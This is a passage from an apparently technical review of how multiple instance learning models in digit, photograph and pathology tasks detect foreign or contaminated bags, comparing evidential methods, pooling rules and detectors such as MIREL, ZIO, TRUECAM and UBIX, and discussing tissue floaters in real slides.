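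Negative expected entropy is also affected by ambiguity. MIREL's certainty was clearly lower for both 4s and 7s, whereas ordinary ABMIL's was lower only for 7s. With MIREL, replacing an ambiguous 4 with clothing may therefore barely change the bag's score.

### Everyday photographs

On CIFAR10, the curves for ABMIL with MIREL were only slightly better than those for ordinary ABMIL. Dirichlet strength seemed to separate the ratios better than negative expected entropy did.

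The AUROCs for wholly foreign bags suggest a much larger improvement, from 0.66 to 0.89 on house numbers and from 0.63 to 0.77 on textures. The plots that showed a slight gain used negative expected entropy, while MIREL's AUROCs used Dirichlet strength, which probably explains part of the discrepancy.

Expected entropy may not rise when a model loses a large amount of evidence. Suppose foreign photographs reduce a bag's α from (100, 10) to (10, 1). Dirichlet strength falls from 110 to 11, but the average prediction stays at 91%. Negative expected entropy rises slightly, from −0.300 to −0.266, as if the model had become more confident.

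MIREL's instance training did not contribute to the improvement on whole bags of photographs. Liu and Ji used a deeper encoder for photographs and found that instance training made it unstable, so they used that training to update only the correction network. The bag model was therefore an ordinary evidential version of ABMIL, and its bag-level results are the same with or without the instance branch.

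Even that version depended heavily on the training term that stops the model from settling on no evidence. Without that term, the AUROC on house numbers averaged 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across training runs, compared with 0.03 when the term was included.

### Slides and image noise

Liu and Ji tested models that detect breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. They used microscope slides containing only foreign tissue and familiar slides with added image noise, but didn't vary the share of foreign tissue on a slide.

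The foreign slides showed prostate cancer. For the noise test, Liu and Ji blurred the patches of the lymph node slides or changed their colours, at three strengths (lighter, light and strong). Unlike a ratio sweep, which varies how much of the bag is foreign, this test varies how much the patches are altered. The table gives the AUROC for telling the altered or foreign slides from the original lymph node slides. All the methods build on ABMIL. The deep ensemble combines ten separately trained copies, and Bayes-MIL treats the attention weights as uncertain.

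| Method | Prostate | Lighter noise | Light noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ABMIL | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| MC Dropout | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bayes-MIL | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Evidential ABMIL | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MIREL | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Ordinary ABMIL was usually more confident about prostate slides than about the lymph node slides it had learned to classify, with an AUROC of 0.42. Liu and Ji attribute such low values to prostate slides being near-OOD, although Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues class them as far-OOD for the same kind of model. The difficulty of telling the two kinds of slide apart also doesn't explain much, because a model that merely couldn't distinguish them should have an AUROC of about 0.5.

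MIREL's 0.83 is too high to come only from mistaking prostate tissue for normal lymph node. The clean test set has 49 tumour slides and 80 normal ones, so a model making that mistake could reach at most 0.69. But some of MIREL's response could be to bag size, since prostate slides average 3,484 patches and lymph node slides average 11,753.

Most of the improvement, from 0.42 to 0.72, comes from evidential outputs alone. The further increase to 0.83 is less certain because results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.12 for evidential ABMIL and 0.08 for MIREL.

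No method could detect the lightest noise. MIREL was slightly ahead of evidential ABMIL at the other two strengths, and Bayes-MIL did best on strong noise but missed light noise almost completely. MIREL's AUROC on single patches with strong noise was only 0.62, so the noise was easier to detect in whole slides than in single patches.

For single prostate patches, skipping the pooling step mattered more than the learned correction. MC Dropout had an AUROC of 0.34 with attention weights and 0.79 with T, while MIREL reached 0.68 with its correction.

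MIREL detected foreign slides better, but its confidence was less useful for finding mistakes on familiar ones. Liu and Ji measured this with the AUROC for separating correct labels from mistakes on familiar bags. With MIREL, the AUROC barely changed on digits but fell from 0.86 to 0.78 on photographs and from 0.72 to 0.62 on slides. The ordinary model's confidence would have been better for catching wrong diagnoses on ordinary lymph node slides.

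### Do evidential models measure ignorance?

The coin comparison suggests that α₀ measures how much a model has learned. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that evidential models don't measure this reliably. One sign is that their uncertainty about what they have learned doesn't vanish even with infinite training data, whereas a million flips should leave hardly any doubt about how a coin is weighted. An evidential network has no actual count of observations like the number of flips, because its evidence is an output that depends on the training objective. MIREL's objective includes a penalty on excessive evidence, and Liu and Ji chose the penalty's strength from five candidate values.

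Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, find that these models are difficult to optimize and that training may not determine a unique answer. They describe the resulting uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. On this view, a bag with an α₀ of 5 may be less familiar to a model than one with an α₀ of 50, but neither number measures how much the model knows.

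A contaminated-bag test arguably needs only a ranking. If clean bags reliably get more evidence than contaminated ones, an operator can set a threshold on clean bags without interpreting the evidence values. Shen and colleagues accept that evidential models can do well on practical tasks, but think they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. If so, it is hard to predict when the ranking will hold for a new kind of foreign material.

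Liu and Ji also offer a theoretical defence, citing work that derives evidential training from PAC-Bayesian bounds. These bounds limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but they normally assume that both come from the same source. They therefore give little reason to expect a model to handle clothing in a bag of digits well.

In a small experiment, Liu and Ji replaced images with points on a plane, in one positive cluster and two negative ones, so they could map the model's uncertainty everywhere. When they scored single points with T, the ordinary model was uncertain only near the boundary between positive and negative points, and was confident far from all the training data. The evidential version was also uncertain in some of the distant regions, but only some, so a foreign instance could still go unnoticed depending on its direction from the training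 data.

The criticism matters most for comparisons between models. The scale of the evidence depends partly on training choices, so a wider spread of curves doesn't prove that MIREL estimates its uncertainty better than ABMIL does. A threshold chosen for one trained model may also fail for another. The ranking can change with retraining too. On clothing, evidential ABMIL's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.08 across five runs, compared with less than 0.01 for MIREL.

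Shen and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty about the model itself, which can improve the estimates and the practical results but needs more computation. MIREL would then lose one of its advantages, which is that it needs only a single pass through one network. By comparison, Liu and Ji's ensemble used ten networks, and their version of MC Dropout needed ten passes.

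## How well do detectors flag wholly foreign bags, and does that carry over to mixed ones?

Liu and Ji reported AUROCs only for wholly foreign bags (r = 1), which most other MIL benchmarks also test. Detectors have improved a great deal on these bags since 2023, and some now separate foreign slides from familiar ones almost perfectly. There is much less evidence about slides with only a little foreign tissue. Performance on those slides depends largely on how a detector combines its patch scores, and one recent rule for combining them makes a detector almost certain to miss a small foreign region.

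### The first benchmark

Le Bescond and colleagues compared six detectors on models with attention pooling. Five start from the classifier's outputs. The simplest of these is softmax confidence, which is the probability of the predicted label. The sixth instead scales the bag's pooled list of numbers to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest list among the training bags. A larger distance marks the bag as more foreign. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six.

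| Model trained on | Foreign bags | Softmax confidence | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Digits | Japanese characters | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Everyday photographs | Scenes | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Everyday photographs | House numbers | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | Textures | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Lymph node patches | Scenes | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Lymph node patches | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.99 |
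| Lymph node patches | Textures | 0.37 | 0.98 |

The tissue model was usually more confident about house numbers than about tissue (AUROC 0.16). A toy example shows how distance can still flag the foreign bag. Suppose the pooled list has only two numbers, and the classifier's raw score is the first. Tissue bags lie near (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which gives 73% confidence. A bag of house numbers at (3, 8) gets 95% confidence, because its score is 3 and the 8 has no effect. After all lists are scaled to length 1, however, this bag is 1.14 away from the nearest tissue bag, and the maximum possible distance is 2.

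The tissue model also labelled only 78% of familiar bags correctly. Its confidence was presumably low for many of them, which would make it easier for foreign bags to score higher.

The distance method works only if the encoder keeps the second number. For tissue and photographs, Le Bescond and colleagues used a frozen encoder pretrained on a huge collection of everyday photographs. Such an encoder has features for many kinds of objects, whether or not the tissue classifier needs them. The digit encoder was trained with the rest of the model, and only to find 5s. If it drops the second number, the foreign bag at (3, 8) becomes (3, 0), which scales to (1, 0), the same position as a familiar bag.

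Le Bescond and colleagues suggest using this difference between encoders to choose a detector. The difference can't fully explain the results, since the same digit encoder gave 0.87 on Japanese characters and the fixed encoder gave only 0.65 on scenes. The score on scenes may be low because they resemble the photographs of dogs, planes and cars that the model learned from.

In a mixed bag, the distance shrinks as foreign images get less of the attention. If the bag is otherwise at (1, 0) and foreign images at (3, 8) get 10% of the attention, the distance is 0.58, compared with 1.14 for a wholly foreign bag. At 1%, it is 0.08, which may well be less than the usual distance between two familiar bags. A detector could therefore have a nearly perfect AUROC at r = 1 whether or not it can flag mixed bags.

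### Scoring the patches first

A detector can also score each patch before any pooling takes place. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues did this by adding an autoencoder to an attention model. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter list and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. It gets good at rebuilding the kind of patches it trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar patch. The bag's score is the average error over its K patches:

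S = (‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + … + ‖x_K − x̂_K‖²) / K

where x is a patch's feature vector and x̂ is the rebuilt version. A second, probabilistic version estimates how likely each patch is under the training distribution, takes the negative logarithm and averages that instead.

For a model trained on lymph nodes, the two versions reached AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on prostate slides and 0.97 and 0.96 on lymph nodes with lymphoma. For a model trained on prostate slides, both reached 1.00 on lymph nodes.

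These results are partly due to the feature vectors, which came from UNI, an encoder pretrained on more than 100 million pathology images. With UNI, even the entropy of an ordinary attention model separated prostate slides with an AUROC of 0.95 and lymphoma slides with 0.90. With an older encoder, some ordinary models scored only about 0.6 on lymphoma. The autoencoder clearly improves detection, but it had little room to do so on prostate slides.

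Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues also tried using the highest error in the bag instead of the average.

| Model trained on | Foreign slides | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node | Prostate | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Lymph node | Lymph node with lymphoma | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Prostate | Lymph node | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prostate | Prostate with artifacts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first and third rows use the same two organs with their roles swapped, yet the highest error failed in the first and succeeded in the third. Bag size probably explains the difference. The prostate slides are small biopsies with fewer patches, and a slide with more patches tends to have a higher maximum score by chance. If ordinary scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the highest of 500 averages about 3.0 and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. Large foreign slides are therefore easier to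 flag among small familiar ones than the reverse, which may partly explain the perfect score in the third row.

The same problem affects probabilities. Geysels, Van Calster and colleagues, in *Calibration in Multiple Instance Learning*, classified ovarian tumours from bags of 1 to 30 ultrasound images and tested each model on a hospital left out of its training. The average and the highest of the single-image probabilities ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.861 for telling malignant tumours from benign ones. But the typical gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 0.020 for the average and 0.144 for the highest. A threshold on the highest value would be hard to interpret if some patients have thirty images and others have one.

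### What an average loses in a mixed bag

The average error has a different weakness, because its shift shrinks in proportion to r. Suppose that familiar and foreign slides have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that this spread stays the same in mixed slides. Then the AUROC at any ratio follows from the one at r = 1:

AUROC(r) = Φ(r · Φ⁻¹(AUROC(1)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. An AUROC of 0.97 at r = 1, as on the lymphoma slides, becomes 0.83 at r = 0.5 and 0.57 at r = 0.1. By r = 0.01 it is 0.51, hardly better than guessing.

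The formula only works when the AUROC is below 1. If wholly foreign slides lie 5 or 50 standard deviations from the familiar ones, the AUROC rounds to 1.00 either way. But for mixed slides at r = 0.1, it is 0.64 in the first case and more than 0.999 in the second. So the closer detectors get to perfect scores on wholly foreign slides, the less we can infer from the benchmarks about mixed ones. It would help if papers also reported the distance between the two groups in standard deviations.

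### Slides with real artifacts

The last row of the table above is the closest these benchmarks come to a natural contaminated-bag test. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues collected 27 prostate slides with blur, foreign tissue or technical faults. The affected area never exceeded 17.5% of a slide, so r was at most about 0.175. Even so, the average error gave an AUROC of 0.999. An ordinary attention model given the same feature vectors reached about 0.77 at best, and DSMIL reached about 0.57.

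This suggests that averaging can find partial contamination, but a difference in where the slides came from could also explain the result. The clean slides came from PANDA, the public prostate collection that also supplied the training data, and Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues report no clean slides from the same source as the artifact slides. If the artifact slides came from a different scanner or laboratory, all of their patches could look slightly unfamiliar, including those without artifacts.

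Under the same assumptions as before, an AUROC of 0.999 means the two groups of slides are about 4.4 standard deviations apart. A staining difference that affects every patch would only need to shift the patches by that much. If the artifacts alone are responsible, they must produce the whole shift from at most 17.5% of the patches, so a slide made entirely of artifacts would lie at least 25 standard deviations away. That might be possible for a badly blurred region.

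There is also some direct evidence for the artifact explanation. In two example slides, the regions pathologists had marked as artifacts got higher scores than the tissue around them. This shows that the autoencoder responds to artifacts, but not that they account for the slides' average scores. Removing the marked patches and scoring the slides again could test that. If the AUROC stayed near 1, the source of the slides would be the likely cause.

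### Looking for familiar tissue

In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison so far, with more than 14,700 slides and 40 rival detectors. Their detector, ZIO, needs no training and relies on a pretrained model that turns both images and text into vectors, so that the vector for a picture of a lung tumour is close to the vector for a phrase describing one. ZIO builds a prototype for each familiar class by averaging the vector for a description of the class with the vector for one example slide. It flags a new slide as foreign if the slide isn't similar enough to any prototype.

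One version of ZIO gives the whole slide a single vector, while the other compares every patch with the class prototypes. The patch version uses top-j pooling, which averages the similarities of the j patches closest to each class's prototype. Kahya and colleagues set j to 10. The slide's familiarity score is the highest of these class averages.

In the main test, the familiar classes were two common types of lung cancer. The patch version detected brain tumours (glioblastoma) easily, with an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR95 of 2%. It did much worse on colon cancers from the same research consortium as the lung slides, with an AUROC of 0.81 and an FPR95 of 80%. Many colon cancers form glands, as one of the two lung cancers does, and can look almost identical to it under a microscope. The whole-slide version did far better on the colon slides, with an AUROC of 0.987 and an FPR95 of 6%.

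The patch version flagged colon cancers from two other consortia more easily, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.96. Breast cancers showed the same pattern, which suggests that differences in slide preparation made the outside slides easier to recognize, but pancreatic cancers showed the reverse.

ZIO had a higher average AUROC than all 40 competing methods, but the comparison may slightly disadvantage them. ZIO works directly on the pretrained vectors, while the other methods worked on an image network that Kahya and colleagues trained on top of those vectors. In the patch setting, nearest-neighbour distance scored only 0.59 on the brain tumours. This would fit the earlier explanation, since training a network to separate two lung cancers doesn't require it to keep features that distinguish lung from brain. A simpler version of ZIO, with one example slide per class and no text, beat most of the competing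 methods in the whole-slide setting.

The hardest cases were rare lung cancers, on which the whole-slide version of ZIO reached 0.87 and the best rival 0.80.

Top-j pooling makes sense for wholly foreign slides. Most of a lung cancer slide can be fat, connective tissue or dead cells, which resemble neither prototype, so averaging over all patches would make the slide look foreign. The ten best matches show whether the slide contains any lung cancer.

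A slide with lung cancer and a scrap of colon still contains lung cancer. If the scrap covers nothing else on the slide, the original ten best matches remain, so the score can't fall, and it can rise if some of the colon patches resemble a lung prototype. If foreign patches replace ordinary ones, the score falls only because the slide has lost some of its best matches. With 10,000 patches and normally distributed similarities, the ten best average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Replacing half of the patches lowers this to 3.2, which is also what a clean slide with 5,000 patches would score, and replacing 90% lowers it to 2.7.

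Kahya and colleagues chose j = 10 after comparing five values between 1 and 100 on rare brain cancers. The foreign slides in that comparison showed other brain cancers throughout, so a rule could ignore small foreign regions without scoring worse.

### Two other slide detectors

*StaDis* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) alters an image slightly and measures how far its features move. The method needs no retraining and works on single patches or whole slides. The tests covered abnormal tissue, rare diseases and frozen sections, which laboratories prepare quickly during an operation. StaDis came first in 23 of 38 experiments and second in another 10. On a mixed slide, measuring the movement patch by patch could reveal a small foreign region, whereas a measurement taken after pooling would also include the ordinary patches.

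*SCULPT* (2026) adjusts its model's prompts to learn typical tissue patterns, and produces both a confidence score for the slide and a map of which patches look foreign. The map could be useful even if the slide's score doesn't change, as long as someone looks at it. Kahya and colleagues note that both methods have been tried on only a few cancer types.

### Mixing foreign slides into a test set

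In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced TRUECAM, a set of safeguards for models that distinguish the same two lung cancers, and tested it with different ratios of foreign to familiar slides. The foreign slides showed cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, eye and uterus. Each slide was either wholly foreign (r = 1) or wholly familiar (r = 0), so the experiment did not test mixed bags.

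TRUECAM gives each patient a set of possible labels, which should include the right one for 95% of patients. When half of the patients had foreign slides and nothing filtered them out, the figure fell to 47.8%. This is almost exactly half of 95%, as expected when half of the patients have a disease that isn't among the options. If 10% of patients had foreign slides, the same reasoning would give about 86%. The drop follows from the share of patients with foreign slides, so it doesn't show how the model responds to a foreign region on a lung slide.

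Zhang, Wang and colleagues then added a detector and a procedure that gives more patients both labels, which amounts to declining to answer. The two additions kept the figure close to 95% over a wide range of prevalences. The detector had an AUROC of 0.949 with an image network trained for this task, and up to 0.984 with a pretrained pathology encoder. But with the network trained for this task, catching 99% of foreign cases meant rejecting 39% of familiar ones. If 1% of cases were foreign, only about one in forty flagged cases would be foreign.

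Two features of TRUECAM could make it less sensitive to mixed slides. First, it removes patches that don't clearly favour either type of lung cancer, which excluded about two thirds of the image network's training patches. An ambiguous-looking foreign scrap could therefore be removed before the detector scores the slide, which may protect the diagnosis but also hides the contamination. Second, one of its two detection scores uses only the 200 patches with the lowest uncertainty, so, like top-j pooling, it measures the most familiar part of the slide.

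### The same slide under three rules

The table gives the approximate share of contaminated slides that each of the three ways of combining patch scores catches at a 5% false-alarm rate. The slides are invented and have 10,000 patches each. Foreign patches have novelty scores 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and all patches on a slide share a small offset, equivalent to a correlation of 0.01 between patches.

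| r | Foreign patches | Average score | Highest score | Ten most familiar patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 6% | over 99% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 13% | over 99% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | over 99% | over 99% | about 40% |
| 1 | 10,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

All three rules are nearly perfect on wholly foreign slides (r = 1), so a benchmark made only of those slides would not show how the rules differ. At r = 0.01, one rule still detects nearly all the mixed slides, while another does no better than chance.

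The highest score looks best here partly because every slide has the same number of patches and the foreign ones are so unusual. In practice, its threshold would have to depend on slide size. Averaging the most unusual 1% of patches would largely remove this dependence, but it would again dilute a region much smaller than 1% of the slide. A laboratory could also run two alarms, one on the average score and one on the most unusual patches, with a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms.

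Another kind of rule compares parts of a slide with each other. In *When Foundation Models Disagree*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtain class probabilities for several chunks of a slide from several pretrained encoders, then measure how much these predictions disagree, using the same calculation as for the mutual information of an ensemble. They used the result to help find wrong diagnoses, not foreign tissue. Suppose that a single encoder gives nine chunks a 95% chance of being positive and a tenth, full of foreign tissue, 5%. The disagreement is 0.21. If the whole slide is foreign and all ten chunks get 95%, the disagreement is zero. Unlike the other rules, this one could therefore fail completely at r = 1 and still find a foreign region on an otherwise ordinary slide.

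## What happens when foreign tissue is added to real slides?

Pathology laboratories sometimes produce mixed bags by accident, because they handle tissue from many patients with the same equipment. Irmakci and colleagues describe three ways this happens. A badly cleaned tool can carry tissue from one specimen to another at the bench where staff cut them up. Loose tissue can drift between samples that soak in the same chamber. And a technician who floats a thin slice of tissue on a water bath before lifting it onto the glass may also pick up a fragment from an earlier patient. Pathologists call these stray fragments floaters, and Layfield, Witt and colleagues (2011), in *Extraneous Tissue*, attributed about 60% of them to the water bath.

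A biopsy needle can also pick up tissue on its way in. Doctors used to reach the prostate mostly through the rectum, which can leave bits of bowel in the sample. More of them now go through the skin, which can leave bits of skin instead. A model trained at one hospital may therefore regularly receive unfamiliar tissue at another.

People find stray tissue more often when they look for it. *Extraneous tissue in surgical pathology* reports a 1994 survey of 275 laboratories, which found it on 0.6% of new slides and on 2.9% of older slides that pathologists re-examined. The American Society of Cytopathology considers the higher figure unsurprising because the re-examination was specifically looking for floaters. Layfield and colleagues found 65 floaters in the quality records of 521,661 slides, but 12 in 1,000 slides that they examined for floaters. A later re-examination, *Erroneous Patient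 Tissue Contaminants in 1574 Surgical Pathology Slides* (2023), found benign contaminants on 3.3% of slides.

Very few floaters seem likely to mislead a pathologist. Pathologists found 0.4% of contaminated new slides severely difficult, and 0.1% of contaminated re-examined slides. Multiplying each percentage by the contamination rate for the same group gives roughly 26 to 29 slides per million with a high risk of causing a mistake. Irmakci and colleagues estimate 120 a year for a laboratory producing a million slides, 30,000 of them contaminated. Their estimate is higher because it applies the 0.4% from new slides to the higher contamination rate from re-examined slides. Pathologists can also use clues that a model trained on one organ lacks. For example, a floater may not match the organ on the request form, or it may appear in only one of several slices from the same block.

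The average contaminant measures about 1 mm². If a placental section covers 300 mm² and a needle biopsy 15 mm², a contaminant of that size makes up 0.3% of the tissue on the placental slide and 6% on the biopsy slide.

### Four models and nine tissues

Irmakci and colleagues trained four attention models, three on placentas and one on prostate needle biopsies. One placental model detected decidual arteriopathy, a disease of blood vessels linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy. Another estimated how many weeks a pregnancy had lasted, and the third distinguished three kinds of lesion from normal tissue. The prostate model detected cancer. The training and test data came from 833 to 2,336 placentas per placental model and from 647 prostate patients. Every model used a fixed encoder pretrained on everyday photographs.

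Irmakci and colleagues took foreign tissue from nine slides: a bladder tumour, blood, colon, fallopian tube, placenta, prostate, skin, small bowel and umbilical cord. They appended random patches from these slides to each patient's bag, so their "10%" is a foreign share of 9.1% in the enlarged bag.

Appending foreign tissue made the bags larger, and no control test added ordinary tissue instead. But different tissues had very different effects at the same percentage, so bag size alone can't explain the errors. The table gives the results for the most harmful combinations.

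| Task | Added tissue | Measure | Nothing added | Smaller amount | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel disease | Prostate | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.69 at 1% | Near 0.5 at 10% |
| Length of pregnancy | Bladder | Average error | 1.66 weeks | 3.36 weeks at 10% | 6.87 weeks at 30% |
| Placental lesions | Blood | False diagnoses of clots | 4 | 26.5 at 20% | 64.2 at 70% |
| Prostate cancer | Bladder | False positives | 20 of 314 | 51 at 10% | 197 at 100% |

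Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, so guessing would score about 0.5. The fractional counts are averages over repeated random draws of foreign patches.

### Different tissues, different mistakes

Adding small bowel, fallopian tube or bladder to slides caused false positives in the vessel-disease model, while blood, umbilical cord or prostate caused false negatives. This fits attention pooling, where foreign patches can raise or lower a slide's score depending on how the classifier scores them.

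Bladder tissue made the pregnancy model underestimate almost every case by a similar amount. The model's R², a measure of how well the estimates track the true values, hardly changed, going from 0.75 to 0.72 even with 30% bladder. A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. If the foreign patches get a share A of the attention and would produce an estimate b on their own, a linear classifier turns the original estimate y into

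(1 − A)y + A·b

With A = 0.2 and b = 10 weeks, an estimate of 40 weeks becomes 34 and one of 30 weeks becomes 26. Their order is unchanged, so a tester who checked only how well the model ranks patients would miss these large errors.

The preprint's abstract gives this model's error as 2.371 weeks at 10% bladder, but its results section gives 2.37 weeks at 5% and 3.36 weeks at 10%. The 10% in the abstract is probably a mistake for 5%.

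Adding blood made the lesion model misclassify normal placentas as having clots. This could easily happen in practice because fresh blood often arrives with a placenta and can make up a third of the tissue on a slide, which the study calls "50%". Irmakci and colleagues report that balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over four classes, fell only from 0.894 to 0.891 at 20% blood. So small a drop is hard to reconcile with about 22 additional false clots. The test set had about 125 cases, so 22 new errors should lower balanced accuracy by at least 0.04, unless many of those cases were already misclassified or the blood corrected other mistakes.

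The most extreme result came from ten bladder patches chosen because the prostate model gave them the most attention. When Irmakci and colleagues added them to every biopsy, 306 of 316 cancer-free biopsies (97%) became false positives. The preprint gives the patches' total area as 0.033 mm², although the stated patch size and magnification imply about 0.14 mm². Both figures are far smaller than an average contaminant. This is a worst case, though, since a real scrap of bladder might not contain such influential patches. The random patches in the table give a better idea of ordinary contamination, and even at 10% they raised the false-positive rate from 6% to 16%.

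*Modern Pathology* published the study in January 2024. Northwestern University called it the first to examine how tissue contamination affects machine-learning models, in *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, mistakes can happen* (2024). Irmakci and colleagues cite earlier individual cases. In one, a floater caused a false diagnosis of metastatic breast cancer. In another, a pancreas model's only false positive among 34 test cases came from stomach tissue picked up by the needle.

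The exact error rates may not carry over to other models or slides. Each foreign tissue came from a single slide, so another bladder tumour might have had a different effect. Newer models often use encoders pretrained on pathology images, and these encoders may represent foreign tissue differently.

### Attention and influence

Foreign patches often got more attention than the patient's own. The pregnancy model gave the average prostate patch twice as much attention as the average placental patch. With 10 prostate patches per 100 placental ones, the prostate patches got 17% of all attention. In one prostate biopsy with 10% bladder tissue, three of the four patches with the most attention were bladder.

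Irmakci and colleagues consider any significant attention to foreign tissue a critical failure, because prostate cancer doesn't arise in the bladder and a model that had learned the biology would ignore bladder tissue. That seems a little strict, since nothing in training taught these models to assign foreign tissue a low weight, and a network that favored neither would give foreign and ordinary patches equal attention. It is more worrying that many foreign tissues received more than an equal share. This also matters to pathologists who use attention maps to check a diagnosis, since a map that highlights foreign tissue would make even a correct answer hard to trust.

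High attention didn't always cause mistakes. Umbilical cord was among the tissues that got the most attention from the pregnancy model, especially in small amounts, but it didn't noticeably increase the error, possibly because its score was close to that of the other tissue. Under the formula above, a patch changes the estimate much only if it has both high attention and an unusual score. If cord alone would produce an estimate of 38 weeks, for example, giving it a fifth of the attention would move a 39-week estimate by only 0.2 weeks.

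In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) report similar evidence from ordinary slides. Removing the patches selected by attention barely changed models' predictions, and keeping only those patches made the predictions worse. Other patches on the slide presumably carried much of the same information. To find out how much a floater affects a prediction, a tester should therefore remove it and rerun the model, as well as measure its attention.

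### Did the models become less confident?

Irmakci and colleagues showed that foreign tissue can do harm. They measured errors and attention but not confidence, so their results don't show whether an alarm based on the model's confidence would have caught the foreign tissue.

The 97% false-positive rate after adding ten bladder patches doesn't show how far the patches raised the biopsies' scores. Suppose the model calls a biopsy cancerous when its raw score is above zero. An alarm for scores close to zero could catch the false positives if most of them scored 0.1, but it would miss them if they scored 3, which would look like a confident prediction.

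One example slide suggests that some errors occur on slides that were already near the threshold. Without bladder tissue, the vessel-disease model correctly called the slide healthy, but its pooled list lay close to the boundary between healthy and diseased patches on a two-dimensional map. Adding 10% bladder tissue moved the list into the diseased group. The model may have had low confidence in such a slide even before contamination, in which case the borderline diagnosis, not the bladder tissue, would trigger the alarm. The map distorts distances, so it is only rough evidence of how close the slide was to being labeled diseased.

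The missing test would be fairly easy to run. The tester could save each slide's raw score at every percentage of foreign tissue and compare it with the same slide's score without any. For the prostate model, the tester would have to measure confidence as the score's distance from the decision threshold, because Irmakci and colleagues trained the model with hinge loss, which doesn't produce probabilities.

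### Leaving out uncertain instances

A model can also reduce the influence of suspicious instances before pooling, to try to protect its answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Reliable Classification* (de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Uncertainty-Based Instance Exclusion (UBIX). Each bag is a three-dimensional scan of the retina, and its instances are the scan's slices. The model grades age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, in five stages. A scan's stage is the highest found in any of its slices.

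If a patient blinks during a scan, some slices come out black. Scanners that are fast or have eye tracking produce far fewer black slices, so a model trained on scans from one machine may handle artifacts from another poorly.

UBIX uses five networks, each of which gives every slice a raw score h for each stage. It then measures how uncertain the group is about the slice, and replaces each raw score with

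g = χ + (h − χ) / (1 + exp(δ(U − γ)))

U is the slice's uncertainty, γ is a cut-off, δ controls how sharply the score drops around the cut-off, and χ is the lowest score for that stage among the slices used to tune the method. Suppose h = 6, χ = −8 and δ = 5. The new score is 4.9 if U is 0.5 below the cut-off, −1 at the cut-off, and −6.9 if U is 0.5 above it. Max pooling then takes the highest score for each stage, so a very uncertain slice has little chance of determining the answer. A stricter version leaves out every slice whose uncertainty is above the cut-off.

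The uncertainty measure takes the order of the stages into account. Ordinary entropy is 0.69 whether the average prediction is split evenly between stages 1 and 2 or between stages 1 and 5. De Vente and colleagues instead add up the entropy at each of the four boundaries between neighbouring stages, which gives 0.69 for the first split and 2.77 for the second. A slice on the border between two neighbouring stages is therefore less likely to lose its influence than one whose predicted stages are far apart.

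De Vente and colleagues trained the models on scans from one manufacturer, Heidelberg, and tested them on scans from two others. The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement with human graders where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The second and third columns of results use the same five networks.

| Test scans | Number | 3D network | Slice-based ensemble | With UBIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 680 | 0.852 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
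| Topcon, all | 1,184 | 0.341 | 0.624 | 0.643 |
| Topcon, with blinks | 33 | 0.084 | 0.479 | 0.708 |
| Bioptigen | 384 | 0.000 | 0.757 | 0.783 |

The abstract highlights that kappa fell from 0.861 to 0.708 with UBIX and from 0.852 to 0.084 with the 3D network. But the lower figures come from only 33 scans, and the 0.708 has a margin of 0.184. On all the Topcon scans, most of the improvement over the 3D network came from grading slices separately, which raised kappa from 0.341 to 0.601 even with a single network. Using five networks raised it to 0.624, and UBIX added only 0.019.

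UBIX seems to help when a scan contains blinks, as its design would suggest. But even on those scans, the AUROC for separating the three later stages from the two earlier ones was almost the same with UBIX (0.873) as without it (0.872). On familiar Heidelberg scans, UBIX lowered kappa slightly.

De Vente and colleagues also added artificial blinks, flipped slices, shadows and noise to the Topcon scans. Each affected scan had one or two damaged groups of neighbouring slices, each containing 2% to 15% of the scan's slices. The experiment varied the share of scans with damage, not the contamination ratio r. The stricter version of UBIX was more robust than the gradual one, perhaps because some damaged slices gave such strong false signals that reducing their influence wasn't enough.

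### Rare disease and confident mistakes

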